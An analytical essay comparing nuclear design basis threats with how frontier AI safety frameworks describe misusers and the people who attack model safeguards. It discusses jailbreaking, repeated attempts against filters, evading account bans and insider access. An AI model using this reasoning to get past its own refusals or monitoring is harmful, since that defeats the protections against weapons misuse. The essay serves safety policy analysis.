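# What a nuclear design basis threat specifies about attackers that frontier AI misuse profiles leave out

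## How a nuclear design basis threat describes an attacker

A design basis threat is the official description of the attackers a nuclear site must be able to withstand. Operators design their protection against it, and regulators use it to test that protection. The description lists attributes such as the attackers' numbers, weapons, knowledge of the site, help from insiders and willingness to die, but does not name specific groups or people.

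A design basis threat gives the operator and the regulator a list of attacker attributes to measure security against. Without one, an operator who knows only that terrorists exist cannot work out how many guards a night shift needs, and a regulator cannot tell whether the operator has done enough.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish frontier safety frameworks, which match dangerous model capabilities with protections. These frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model mainly by their expertise. Nuclear regulators list expertise as one attribute among many. Whether the other attributes matter for AI depends first on what the nuclear description specifies and what it leaves open.

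In the United States, design basis threats are written by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, they have been part of the regulations since 1979, and a plant's physical protection must defend against them "with high assurance". One of the two threats covers radiological sabotage, an attack meant to release radiation, and the other covers the theft or diversion of material that could go into a weapon. Each licensee uses the description to write a defensive plan for its site, which the NRC reviews.

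Other states set their own design basis threats, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes non-binding advice on how to do it. The current version is *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (NSS 10-G, Rev. 1, 2021). Under this guidance, the state picks a lead authority to decide on the threat. Intelligence services, police and the military first contribute what they know, and operators comment on cost and practicality.

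### The current US rule, item by item

Section 73.1(a)(1) of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations describes the sabotage threat. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, gives the wording as of 16 July 2026 under the title *Purpose and scope*.

A nuclear design basis threat first describes the type of attack: a determined and violent assault from outside, an attack by stealth, or deception, including diversions. A plant must be ready for attackers who can operate in each of four ways: as one group through one entry point, as several groups through several entry points, as a mix of groups and lone individuals, and as individuals who each use a different entry point. The draft of this passage said "one or more teams", and critics pointed out that an operator could read the "or" as a choice and plan for a single team. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not fully accept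 the criticism, but it reworded the phrase in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced much of today's wording. A defence that can stop only one group, or only several small ones, now fails the rule.

Under the rule, the attackers are well trained, including in military skills, and dedicated, willing to kill or be killed. They also know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or locations needed for a successful attack. A single sub-item covers their skill, commitment and knowledge of the target. The words about being killed date from 2007, although the Commission maintained that it had assumed that level of commitment since its first design basis threats.

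The attackers also have knowledgeable inside help, which may be active (opening a door, disabling an alarm or joining the violence), passive (only supplying information) or both. In 2007 the Commission removed the word "individual" from this provision so that the help no longer has to come from a single person.

The design basis threat gives attackers "suitable" weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy. The older wording was "up to and including", which made these weapons the upper limit; they are now an example. Attackers also have whatever equipment they can carry by hand, including incapacitating agents and explosives, and land or water vehicles to bring people and equipment close to the vital areas. Before 2007, the threat did not include boats, and the land vehicles had to be four-wheel drive.

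Besides the assault, the public rule lists an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a waterborne vehicle and a cyber attack. Either bomb may be coordinated with the assault. The rule describes the armed raider in full but gives the internal threat and the cyber attack only three words each, with nothing on the insider's position, the hacker's skill or the means either might have.

The Commission can remove individual attributes from the list for a class of site. Some classes of licensee do not have to defend against attackers' vehicles or vehicle bombs, and operators who store spent fuel under a general licence do not have to defend against the waterborne bomb. The theft and sabotage threats are worded almost identically, although the unpublished guidance differs between the two.

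The wording given above is as it stood on 16 July 2026, while the rules around it were being revised. A proposal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), then open for comment until 27 July, would shift physical security from prescriptive requirements towards performance-based ones. Its summary of major provisions covers access authorisation, cybersecurity, the handling of protected information and training, and lists no change to the attributes of the attacker. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) calls the plan a dramatic weakening of plant defences. The deadline for final rules is 18 months after 23 May 2025, in late November 2026, according to the commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor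 license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency called a different rule, on the reuse of test data, the first major change to its reactor regulations following the order. This suggests the security rule was not yet final when the test-data rule came out.

### What the Commission keeps back

The public rule does not specify the number of attackers, the size of their bombs or their exact weapon types. It mentions groups and individuals, but its wording could describe a force of three people or thirty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts these details in adversary characteristics documents, which contain classified material or a protected category called Safeguards Information, and shows them only to people with both clearance and a need to know. Its stated reason is operational security. An attacker could use a published figure to decide how many people to bring. The IAEA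 also advises states to protect any design basis threat in actual use as sensitive information.

Before 2007, the US text roughly indicated the number of attackers with the phrases "several persons" and "small group". The Commission removed both because they were too subjective to clarify anything.

The Commission described how it had arrived at the real figure. Analysts looked at group size in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, keeping the few very large attacks in the sample, and compared the result with earlier analyses to look for long-term trends. They also compared it with the small number of known attacks on protected facilities and with terrorist manuals on armed assault. Law enforcement, intelligence and homeland security agencies took part. The method is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the result. An analysis that includes the largest attacks can still produce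 a figure well below their size, depending on where the analysts set the cutoff, and the Commission did not publish its cutoff.

Several commenters wanted the design basis threat to include a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001. The Commission replied that the US government's terrorism report for that year had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted one act by four teams. The number of attackers in "one attack" therefore depends on whether the hijackings are counted together or separately. Other commenters proposed up to two dozen attackers. The Commission responded by pointing to its new wording on multiple groups and gave no number.

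The secrecy also led to a legal dispute. The Commission had shown drafts of the unpublished documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois. Critics argued that it could now change the specifics without telling anyone else, and that this amounted to secret rulemaking. The Commission answered that the documents are guidance without legal force, that everything binding is in the public text, and that members of the public had commented on numbers, explosives and weapons without seeing the documents. Awkwardly, this means that the figures appear only in documents that aren't binding. But the arrangement lets the Commission, which periodically reviews the threat with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies, adjust the details without a new rule as long as they stay within the scope of the public wording.

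The rule sets no limit on how long an attack may last or how long the attackers may have prepared for it. When the Commission listed the details it was withholding, it included bomb size, attacker numbers and exact weapons, but not duration. Unlike the number of attackers, a time limit therefore seems to be absent from the description rather than kept secret.

### The IAEA's twenty attributes and its blank form

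The IAEA's list is longer. Paragraph 5.19 gives twenty attributes that a state should consider, as a minimum, for each threat it identifies, though data may be lacking for some of them. The appendix adds a model design basis threat, a form on which the authority writes in a number, chooses between "low" and "high", ticks off skills or answers yes or no. The form has one column for armed attackers and one for unarmed attackers, and its rows are grouped into common, physical and cyber attributes. Here are the list, the form and the US sabotage rule side by side.

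| Attribute in the IAEA list | Entry in the IAEA form | Public US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | none | none |
| Persistence | long-term and/or repeated attacking capability (cyber rows only) | none |
| Dedication, including risk to own life | willing to kill, yes or no; willing to die, yes or no | dedicated; willing to kill or be killed |
| Demonstrated capabilities | none | none |
| Intentions | theft, yes or no; sabotage, yes or no | sabotage (theft is a separate threat) |
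| Number in the group | a number | no figure |
| Weapons | type, from knives to automatic weapons | "suitable", including automatic weapons |
| Explosives | type and quantity | hand-carried; land and water vehicle bombs |
| Tools | physical, software and hardware tools | hand-carried equipment |
| Transport | no separate row | land and water vehicles |
| Modes of access | pathway: air, road, rail, water, underground | one or several entry points; cyber attack |
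| Influence over operations or staff | no separate row; influence on supply chain, yes or no | only through inside help |
| Tactics | stealth and/or force | violent assault, stealth, deception, diversion |
| Planning skills | diversion, simultaneous small groups, blended attack | only as implied by coordinated attacks |
| Practical skills and experience | technical skills, from a list | well trained, including military training |
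| Computer skills | "expertise", from a list | none beyond "a cyber attack" |
| Knowledge of the target | facility layout; IT system | enough to identify key equipment or locations |
| Funding | low or high | none |
| Insiders | active or passive, violent or non-violent, and job role | active, passive or both; separate internal threat |
| Support structures | none | none |

The form is less detailed than the list. The list's entry for funding includes the sources of the money and how the attackers get access to it, but the form reduces this to a single word. The form also omits the attacker's past record and local sympathisers.

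The guide does not define persistence or measure it in hours or days. It comes closest to a definition when it tells states to consider persistent adversaries who plan attacks in several stages over extended periods. In the form, the persistence row offers only a long-term capability, a repeated one, or both. Persistence is listed among the cyber attributes, so the model has no place to record that an armed group might return. The operator uses measured times later, when building attack scenarios and comparing the attackers' penetration times with the delays that walls and locks impose.

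The form uses the word "expertise" only for cyber skills, which range from social engineering to knowledge of the site's own computer systems. On the list, skill and knowledge take up four of the twenty entries: planning, practical skills, computer skills and knowledge of the target. They are listed separately because an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. A trained soldier may have no idea which building matters, while a disgruntled technician may know exactly which one but never have handled a weapon. A single grade for "expertise" would rate both as middling and hide the difference between them.

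The US column leaves out funding, persistence, support structures and motive. AI frameworks therefore can't be measured against a single nuclear list. They differ from both nuclear documents on some attributes, and only from the IAEA's on others.

### From threat assessment to design basis threat

A state begins with a national threat assessment. Its agencies collect intelligence and open information about possible adversaries, discard what is not credible and record the rest. The IAEA wants them to include credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated, since a defence built only for known threats may fail against later ones. The state then works through five tasks to turn this assessment into a design basis threat.

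Screening comes first. Analysts identify the targets where a malicious act could have unacceptable radiological consequences, then determine which adversaries could carry out such an act. They may drop those that could not. The IAEA warns against discounting an adversary because the plant's existing defences would stop it, since an operator might later remove those defences on the ground that nothing in the design basis threat called for them.

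Analysts consider motivation only at this stage. They may exclude a capable adversary that seems to have neither the motivation nor the intention to attack. The IAEA urges caution when such an adversary is highly capable, because the evidence about motive may be weak, and it wants the reasons for every exclusion recorded in case new information emerges. By the time anyone fills in the form, the state has already decided that this attacker wants to attack, and the form has no row for why. The rows on willingness to kill and to die bear on how the attacker would behave during the attack, and on whether guards can count on the attacker to give up when success becomes unlikely.

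Next the analysts sort the remaining adversaries into types and collate their attributes. The attributes define each type, and labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" are only for convenience. Paragraph 6.16 requires the result to be a combination of attributes that could realistically occur together in one attacker, so the analysts may not simply combine the most extreme attribute of each adversary.

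Suppose an assessment finds a poor but suicidal cell, and also a rich smuggling ring that has bribed a guard and whose members want to survive. Combining the most dangerous attributes of each would produce a rich, suicidal force with a guard in its pay, which nobody has observed. Such a force might exist one day, and the rule lets analysts include it if they have some reason to think that its attributes go together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach. Its staff start from tactics that adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and it does not intend its threats to be worst cases, because one can always conceive of a worse attack.

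The third task brings in policy considerations. A state may raise the assumed capabilities to allow for limited intelligence or for a threat that is likely to grow. It may also weigh what protection costs society against what it prevents, and compare nuclear sites with other dangerous targets such as stores of chemicals or biological agents. The IAEA notes that states tend to raise the attacker's assumed capabilities out of caution and lower them to limit cost. A finished design basis threat therefore reflects both findings about adversaries and a decision about how much security to pay for.

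The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept that description of its own rule. Commenters had suspected that cost explained the limits of the threat. The commission replied that a 1987 federal court decision bars it from weighing economic factors when it decides what level of protection is adequate, and that it had not done so. It added that it may consider the relative costs of different methods when it works out, in unpublished documents and other guidance, how plants should implement and comply with the rule. Cost therefore plays no part in the public attributes but can influence the guidance, and outsiders cannot see how much.

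The fourth task is to adapt the attributes to particular facilities, considering factors such as location, design and local threats. The Commission again differs from the IAEA here. It rejected a request for a separate design basis threat for each plant and holds that one should apply to all comparable facilities, with each site's security plan addressing local differences. The fifth task is to hear comments from other authorities and affected parties and finalize the text. The IAEA then suggests a review about every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an event anywhere changes the understanding of the threat.

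The description then goes to operators, who write attack scenarios from it and build defences to match. In the United States, the Commission has tested those defences with mock commando raids. According to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, it will run these raids itself until 2028 and then oversee exercises that the plants stage.

### Attackers beyond the design basis

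Some adversaries pass the screening but are still left out of the design basis threat. The IAEA has each state set a level of capability above which the state, rather than the operator, has the main responsibility for the response. Attackers above that level are "beyond the design basis", which does not mean they are unlikely. The state covers them in its contingency plan, and the operator may still have to help protect the site or limit the damage.

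The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits the design basis threat to the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. It sets this limit because private guards generally have access only to weapons that civilians can own, the law restricts their tactics, and only the military and the police have the most powerful systems. If the threat included an attacker that only those systems could defeat, a plant would have to mount a defense that it is not allowed to mount.

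The Commission revised its threats because of an attack with airliners, and about 820 of the 919 comments on its draft asked it to consider steel barriers or similar shields against aircraft. It still left aircraft out. Active defence would need weapons such as ground-based missiles, which are the responsibility of the Department of Defense. Plants did have to prepare measures to limit the effects of a crash, and the Commission judged these sufficient without the barriers. The public threat therefore includes boats but not planes, which would mislead a reader who took it for a forecast of likely attacks.

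Critics saw a gap between the attackers a plant must stop and those the military is prepared to stop, and they asked for a clear boundary. The Commission refused, saying that a fixed division of responsibilities was neither possible nor desirable and that plants and government should plan their responses together. It expects guards who face a stronger force than the rule describes to keep fighting, with diminishing effect. This leaves largely unanswered who would stop an attacker slightly stronger than the rule describes. But it does clarify that the rule limits what a licensee must guarantee, and that the licensee must still respond to stronger attackers.

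The line also does not depend on who the attackers are. An older US rule, from 1967, exempts plants from defending against enemies of the state. The worry at the time was that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. Commenters asked why the rule did not cover al-Qaeda. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that the two ideas are separate, because the design basis threat describes a range of attacks and capabilities regardless of the attackers' identity, sponsorship or nationality. A private group can be beyond the design basis without government backing. The line can also move when the attackers have not changed. The Commission wrote that if private guards obtain better means of response, it may become reasonable to expect more of them, and it could raise the design basis threat to match.

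## How frontier AI frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model

Frontier safety frameworks describe the people who might misuse a model as part of defining a dangerous capability, usually in a phrase of a few words. The definition involves people because a model can only help make a biological weapon by helping somebody.

### The wording of seven developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) each give their own account of who might misuse a model. The wording below for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI comes from Zhang (2026), *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang surveyed twelve developers' frameworks and copied out the phrases that describe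 a threat actor in connection with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The survey used the versions in force on 21 April 2026, so these four developers may have changed their wording since.

OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three and the most likely to change. It has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cyber. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applied that threshold to the model in much the same terms as the 2025 text. The company was still using the rating when it released a model for vetted security customers on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.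 Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases and a review before each stage of deployment. The procedures have changed, but the 2025 definitions appear to still be in force.

The last column of the table shows which of the IAEA's twenty attributes each wording states or implies. "Resources" counts as funding, the nearest attribute on the IAEA's list, although the word could also cover staff or equipment.

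| Developer and version | Chemical and biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Nuclear attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"; for novel weapons, a "well-resourced team" | no cyber threshold | states skill and funding; implies group size |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "novice" actors with a basic technical background; for novel weapons, "an expert" | nobody at High; "unilateral actors" at Critical | states skill; implies motive (terrorism) and, for cyber, acting alone |
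| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" | states funding; implies state support |
| Meta, April 2026 | "small cells of low or moderate skill actors"; "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors"; "a group with extensive resources" | nobody; expert teams appear only as a yardstick | states skill and funding; implies group size |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | a "medium-skilled actor"; "an existing expert" | a "low-skilled actor"; "a well-resourced and expert actor" | states skill and, for cyber, funding |
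| Amazon, February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor" | states skill |
| xAI, December 2025 | nobody | nobody | none |

Skill appears in five of the seven frameworks, more often than any other attribute. Developers also describe it more carefully than the others, using education as the measure. Anthropic, for example, defines a basic background as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Microsoft's expert has a PhD-level education in a related field. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker has an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations, and the description includes almost nothing else.

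The skill the frameworks describe is nearly always knowledge of the weapon or of hacking. The nuclear lists include knowledge of the target. The nearest AI equivalent is knowledge of the model's safeguards, including what the filters catch and how soon anyone looks at a flagged account. None of the seven frameworks mentions this knowledge when describing the person the model might help.

Resources are the main exception. Google DeepMind's wording mentions resources but not skill. Anthropic and Meta add resources at their higher biological thresholds, and Microsoft adds them for cyber. Only Anthropic gives a figure, in a footnote describing a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programs. The others give no amount, so a reader cannot tell whether "well-resourced" means a wealthy individual or a government ministry.

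The frameworks rarely specify how much time an attacker has. Meta's cyber section refers to vulnerabilities that would take human expert teams a month or more to find, but that month measures how much work the model saves, not how long an attacker may keep trying. Some smaller developers gave more detail. Magic, a coding-model company whose 2024 policy is also in Zhang's survey, described a malicious actor who has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, wrote of "even a determined actor", which is the only mention of determination in the survey. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI did not describe who might misuse their models.

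Anthropic has changed the actor in its threshold for novel weapons more than once. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Zhang found that by April 2026 the example was a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May, explaining only that it wanted to track the threat of concern better. The July text describes a well-resourced team that lacks only a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, and the biological wording no longer mentions a state. The description gives the team money and ordinary scientific talent so that expertise remains the only obstacle, and the threshold still measures danger by whether the model can supply that expertise in the specialist's place.

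### Detail in the reports on individual models

Frameworks are general policies, and developers give more detail about particular risks in the documents they publish with a model. Anthropic promises to specify its threat models in a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI has staff compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. Meta promises preparedness reports that list the attacks it tried against its own protections and justify its choice of attacks. Meta's reports would come closest to describing an attacker, though they would describe methods more than people.

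These reports do not necessarily add to the framework's description of the attacker. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, after testing Claude Opus 4.6, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The threshold then in force already specified that actor. Zhang also cites the system cards for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 for their accounts of expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the adversary. The results depend heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have, so a reader can learn something about the assumed attacker from the test if the developer reports it in enough detail.

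The developers' own analysis may also be more specific than what they publish. Meta considered both state and non-state actors in developing its threat scenarios, but like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, it withholds details. It is keeping back the scenarios' full steps while it considers how to balance transparency against security. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to stop anyone exploiting it. Nuclear operators, however, receive the restricted figures, and inspectors test against them. The AI frameworks have no equivalent. The developer writes the description, builds the defence and, in most cases, decides whether it is good enough. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers, who would see minimally redacted reports, but it requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses its automated-research threshold.

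Zhang objects that labels give a tester nothing to test against. They leave undefined what makes someone an expert and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. Several developers promise realistic evaluations, but an evaluation can be realistic only relative to a particular actor. Meta's "small cells" and Anthropic's "relatively small teams" are no more precise than the "small group" that the Commission removed from its own rule.

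A technical setting can contain an assumption about the attacker. Meta's first cyber tests use a measure called pass@10, the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts at a task. Meta rates a model as moderate risk or lower if it stays below 75 per cent in every category of simple challenge. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred would better reflect an attacker's resources. A patient attacker with money could make a hundred attempts, and might find a use for a model that fails most of the time. Meta does not explain its choice of ten in terms of an attacker's patience or budget.

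Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no description of who might misuse their models, so they are largely missing from the survey. These companies need one most, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### The person the model helps

An actor description can serve two purposes, and much of the apparent vagueness comes from confusing them. In a capability threshold, the description identifies the assisted actor, the person whom the developer imagines the model helping. The threshold is about uplift, the difference between what this person can do with the model and without it. Uplift depends heavily on what the person can already do. A protocol that a virologist knows by heart gives the virologist no uplift but may give a chemistry graduate a lot.

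OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its example of a baseline. Both developers set a starting level of knowledge and ask how far the model raises it, so expertise is a sensible unit of measurement.

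The skill a person needs to benefit from a model also determines how many people it could make dangerous. If a model helps only experts, it strengthens a small group who could already do much of the work. If it helps graduates with basic training, the number of possible attackers is far larger. OpenAI accordingly describes the risk at its High level as an increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors. For experts, OpenAI's concern is instead a new kind of weapon.

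Evaluators can also recruit participants by expertise. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang summarises, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave biosecurity knowledge tasks to two groups of novices. The group with access to several frontier models was about four times as accurate as the group with ordinary internet search. Evaluators could not run the same comparison on people willing to die for a cause. Besides participants with a given level of education, a trial needs a time limit, a set of tasks and some amount of support. Zhang argues that each of these can change the result while the framework's description of the person stays the same.

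The expertise measure also has a gap. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 text, points out that the High biological threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" includes both a gifted obsessive and someone who barely passed a degree ten years ago. The first may succeed where nearly all other novices fail, perhaps because of persistence, which the novice label doesn't capture.

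Developers weigh more than expertise when choosing which risks to track. Both OpenAI and Meta require a risk to be "net new", meaning that the outcome would not be possible at that scale, by that actor or for that cost without frontier AI. They therefore consider cost and the actor's identity before writing a threshold, but the threshold itself mostly omits both, as the IAEA's form omits motivation.

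### The person who attacks the safeguards

A design basis threat describes the people who might attack a nuclear facility's protection, not those who would benefit from a stolen fuel rod. The corresponding person in AI is the safeguard attacker, who tries to get prohibited help from a model despite refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks.

The person a model helps and the person who attacks its safeguards may be the same, but the developer can't assume so. A student who has never worked in a laboratory may have spent years getting round content filters for fun. Someone else with no interest in weapons may find and publish a reusable bypass, which a would-be poisoner then copies. Even if a threshold concerns help to novices, the person attacking the safeguards may still be highly skilled at doing so, and a developer who assumes that person is a novice would set the protection too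 low.

Zhang's survey doesn't separate the people a model might help from the attackers its safeguards should resist. Its Anthropic entry puts people with basic technical backgrounds, who belong to the first group, in the same column as "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", who belong to the second. This doesn't matter for checking the frameworks' wording, and the extracted phrases match the OpenAI and Meta texts. But anyone who counts attributes from the table alone would count more for the capability thresholds than they contain.

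For at least one purpose, Google DeepMind treats the person who would misuse a model and the person who would steal it as the same. In the wording that Zhang extracts, the low- and medium-resourced actors likely to gain most from chemical or biological help are unlikely to pose a theft threat at the level of RAND's third attacker category, which covers crime syndicates and insiders. If so, security against theft can be lower than it would otherwise need to be. This reasoning holds for actors who must steal the model themselves, but it weakens if a more capable thief could take the model for other reasons and then sell or publish it, because low-resourced actors would then receive the help without having to get past the security.

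The Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta frameworks all have safeguard sections that address the second person directly, in three quite different ways.

Anthropic describes potential misusers in the standards it sets for developers. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that individual users and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. The developer will probably need measures that attackers cannot "reliably, sustainably circumvent" by jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safeguards. This wording implies some persistence, since a single lucky answer would not count as a reliable or sustained bypass. For novel weapons, the standard extends to attackers with ample money and staff.

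These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the first one itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. For the second, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use, but does not say they will stop the well-staffed attacker. It thus measures them against its earlier safeguards rather than against an attacker. The company says it separated its plans from its recommendations because catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and one that paused alone might leave the lead to others with weaker protections. It also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations and mitigations will be needed. A nuclear operator, by contrast, must defend against the attacker specified in its rule.

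Anthropic describes attackers most fully at a different threshold, for models that could automate research. There it includes users backed by top-tier states and malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, so leaving both out of the biological rows was a choice about where they belong. At the same threshold, Anthropic also wants its internal testers to become better at finding bypasses than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, which defines the opponent by reference to real people who have tried to find them.

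OpenAI describes its attacker largely through tests. Its appendix on malicious users mentions professional hackers who scale up cyberattacks and terrorists who consult a model about a biological weapon. It sets out three claims that a safeguard might support: users can't get dangerous help, monitors catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or the people with access won't misuse it. OpenAI suggests checking the first claim by measuring testers' success against the resources they use, and the second by measuring how many accounts testers can create undetected on a given budget. It also lists identity checks that stop a banned user from returning with many new accounts as one way to establish trust.

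These tests include money, effort and repeated attempts, which is more than the word "novice" suggests, but OpenAI does not specify how much of each to assume. A result of one success per thousand hours could be excellent against a bored teenager but useless against a paid team. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative and says that many of the techniques need further research. The framework leaves the decision to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether the remaining risk is small enough, and to the company's leadership.

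Meta comes nearest to an explicit definition. It models "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities depend on how it deploys the model. In a closed deployment, they reach the model through the programming interface and use the best current techniques, manual or automated. If the model is open-weight or customers can fine-tune it, they can also change its behaviour by further training. Meta says this approach ties the description to realistic scenarios instead of a fixed list of attack techniques. That is a reasonable argument, because a list from last year would omit this year's methods, and access does determine what anyone can try. But it does not justify leaving out the number of attackers or their time and money, which are not techniques and do not go out of date in the same way.

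Meta also sets a numerical standard, which is rare. On a test of dangerous biology questions called BioTIER, it requires refusals or safe answers to at least 80 per cent of requests, and to at least 40 per cent when testers use a typical set of attacks, so up to 60 per cent of answers under attack may be unsafe. The company calls this an illustration and may set a higher bar for a more capable model. The standard counts answers, so it doesn't limit how many requests one person can make or how long an account stays open. For cyber, Meta plans to study the motivation, funding and skill of relevant attackers and defenders once a model reaches its threshold.

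The next table compares the three descriptions with the nuclear attributes. An entry means that the attribute appears in the developer's account of safeguards, even if only as something to measure.

| Attribute of the safeguard attacker | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | no grade | examples such as professional hackers | "competent" |
| Funding or resources | "well-resourced" at higher thresholds | success per resources, no amount | costs may count, no amount |
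| Number in the group | small teams; well-staffed at higher thresholds | counts accounts, not people | none |
| Persistence | "sustainably"; attackers keep adapting | returning banned users | none |
| Access | products or stolen weights | varies with deployment | programming interface, fine-tuning or weights |
| Inside help | at the automated-research threshold | internal actors at Critical level | for theft of or tampering with weights |
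| Motivation | none | terrorism as an example | "incentivized" |
| Willingness to be caught | none | none | none |

All three developers describe attackers more fully than their capability thresholds alone suggest. Each considers someone beyond the assisted novice, and together they touch on most of the table's rows. But none combines the attributes into one attacker, as the IAEA requires a state to do, so a tester cannot tell whether the well-funded attacker is also the patient one. No cell gives a figure for group size, time or money. The evidence for the remaining developers is thinner. Zhang quotes Microsoft as wanting evaluators to extrapolate from the resources used in testing to those available to real actors, but this concerns how capable the model is. Zhang's survey contains no safeguard attacker for Amazon or xAI, which is weak evidence that they lack one, because its table also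 omits Meta's competent adversaries, which Zhang quotes elsewhere.

### When a missing attribute matters

AI misuse profiles can reasonably leave out some details that nuclear rules include. The US nuclear rule covers attackers who arrive by boat, for example, but AI companies don't need to consider boats because a model's refusal works the same way wherever the user is. Deciding which omissions are faults requires a standard other than the comparison with nuclear rules, because those rules describe people who must physically reach a building.

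From here on, an omitted attribute counts as important if changing it, while holding expertise constant, changes whether a safeguard is sufficient. A safeguard is sufficient if it keeps risk at or below the developer's target. Expertise includes both knowledge of the weapon and skill at getting past safeguards.

Suppose an imaginary filter stops 99 per cent of prohibited requests, and two people with identical skill try to get past it. The first makes one attempt and has a 1 per cent chance of success. The second makes a hundred attempts and, if the attempts were independent, would have a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again, while a person who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Even so, a developer might well accept the filter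 against the first person and reject it against the second, in which case the number of attempts would pass the test. It might not pass if the developer closes accounts after two blocked requests and the second person cannot open new ones.

Whether an attacker's attribute matters depends on the safeguard. An attribute that makes no difference to a refusal may matter a great deal for an identity check or account closure.

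Holding expertise constant is harder for some attributes than for others. Money can buy a specialist, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. If funding helps an attacker only by paying for a specialist, the existing expertise wording already covers the danger, provided the developer applies it to the whole team. If funding also pays for more attempts, accounts or computing, it has a further effect that the word "expert" does not capture, and only that effect counts under the test. This makes the test somewhat conservative, since real attackers acquire these things together, but without the restriction nearly every attribute would pass because it makes an attacker more capable in general.

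## Time available and persistence

Time is easier to separate from expertise than money is, because the same person could have either one hour or three months for an attack. In nuclear security, operators account for time in the attack scenarios they build from the design basis threat.

### The race against the guards

Under paragraph 7.11 of the IAEA guide, a scenario should include the attackers' likely path, the time they need to get past each physical or computer barrier, and the probability of detecting them on the way. Those times depend on the tools, training and tactics in the design basis threat. The operator can therefore calculate them, so the regulator does not need to specify a duration in the threat.

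A site usually cannot post guards at every target. O'Reilly's *Access Delay*, a chapter from a textbook on physical protection, gives this as the reason for barriers, which delay attackers after detection until responders arrive. A barrier that attackers cross undetected gives responders no extra time.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training course on scoring a site's defences, states the condition for arriving in time. The guards' response time, counted from the alarm, must be shorter than the time the attackers still need. If the attackers' whole task takes T seconds, the alarm comes at second t and the guards need R seconds, then:

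R < T − t

In the course's first example, a thief takes 130 seconds to get from the perimeter to the target and back, and the guards need 50 seconds to respond, so the alarm must come within the first 80 seconds.

| Alarm at | Time the attackers still need | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 50 seconds early |
| 55 seconds | 75 seconds | 25 seconds early |
| 80 seconds | 50 seconds | just as the attackers leave |
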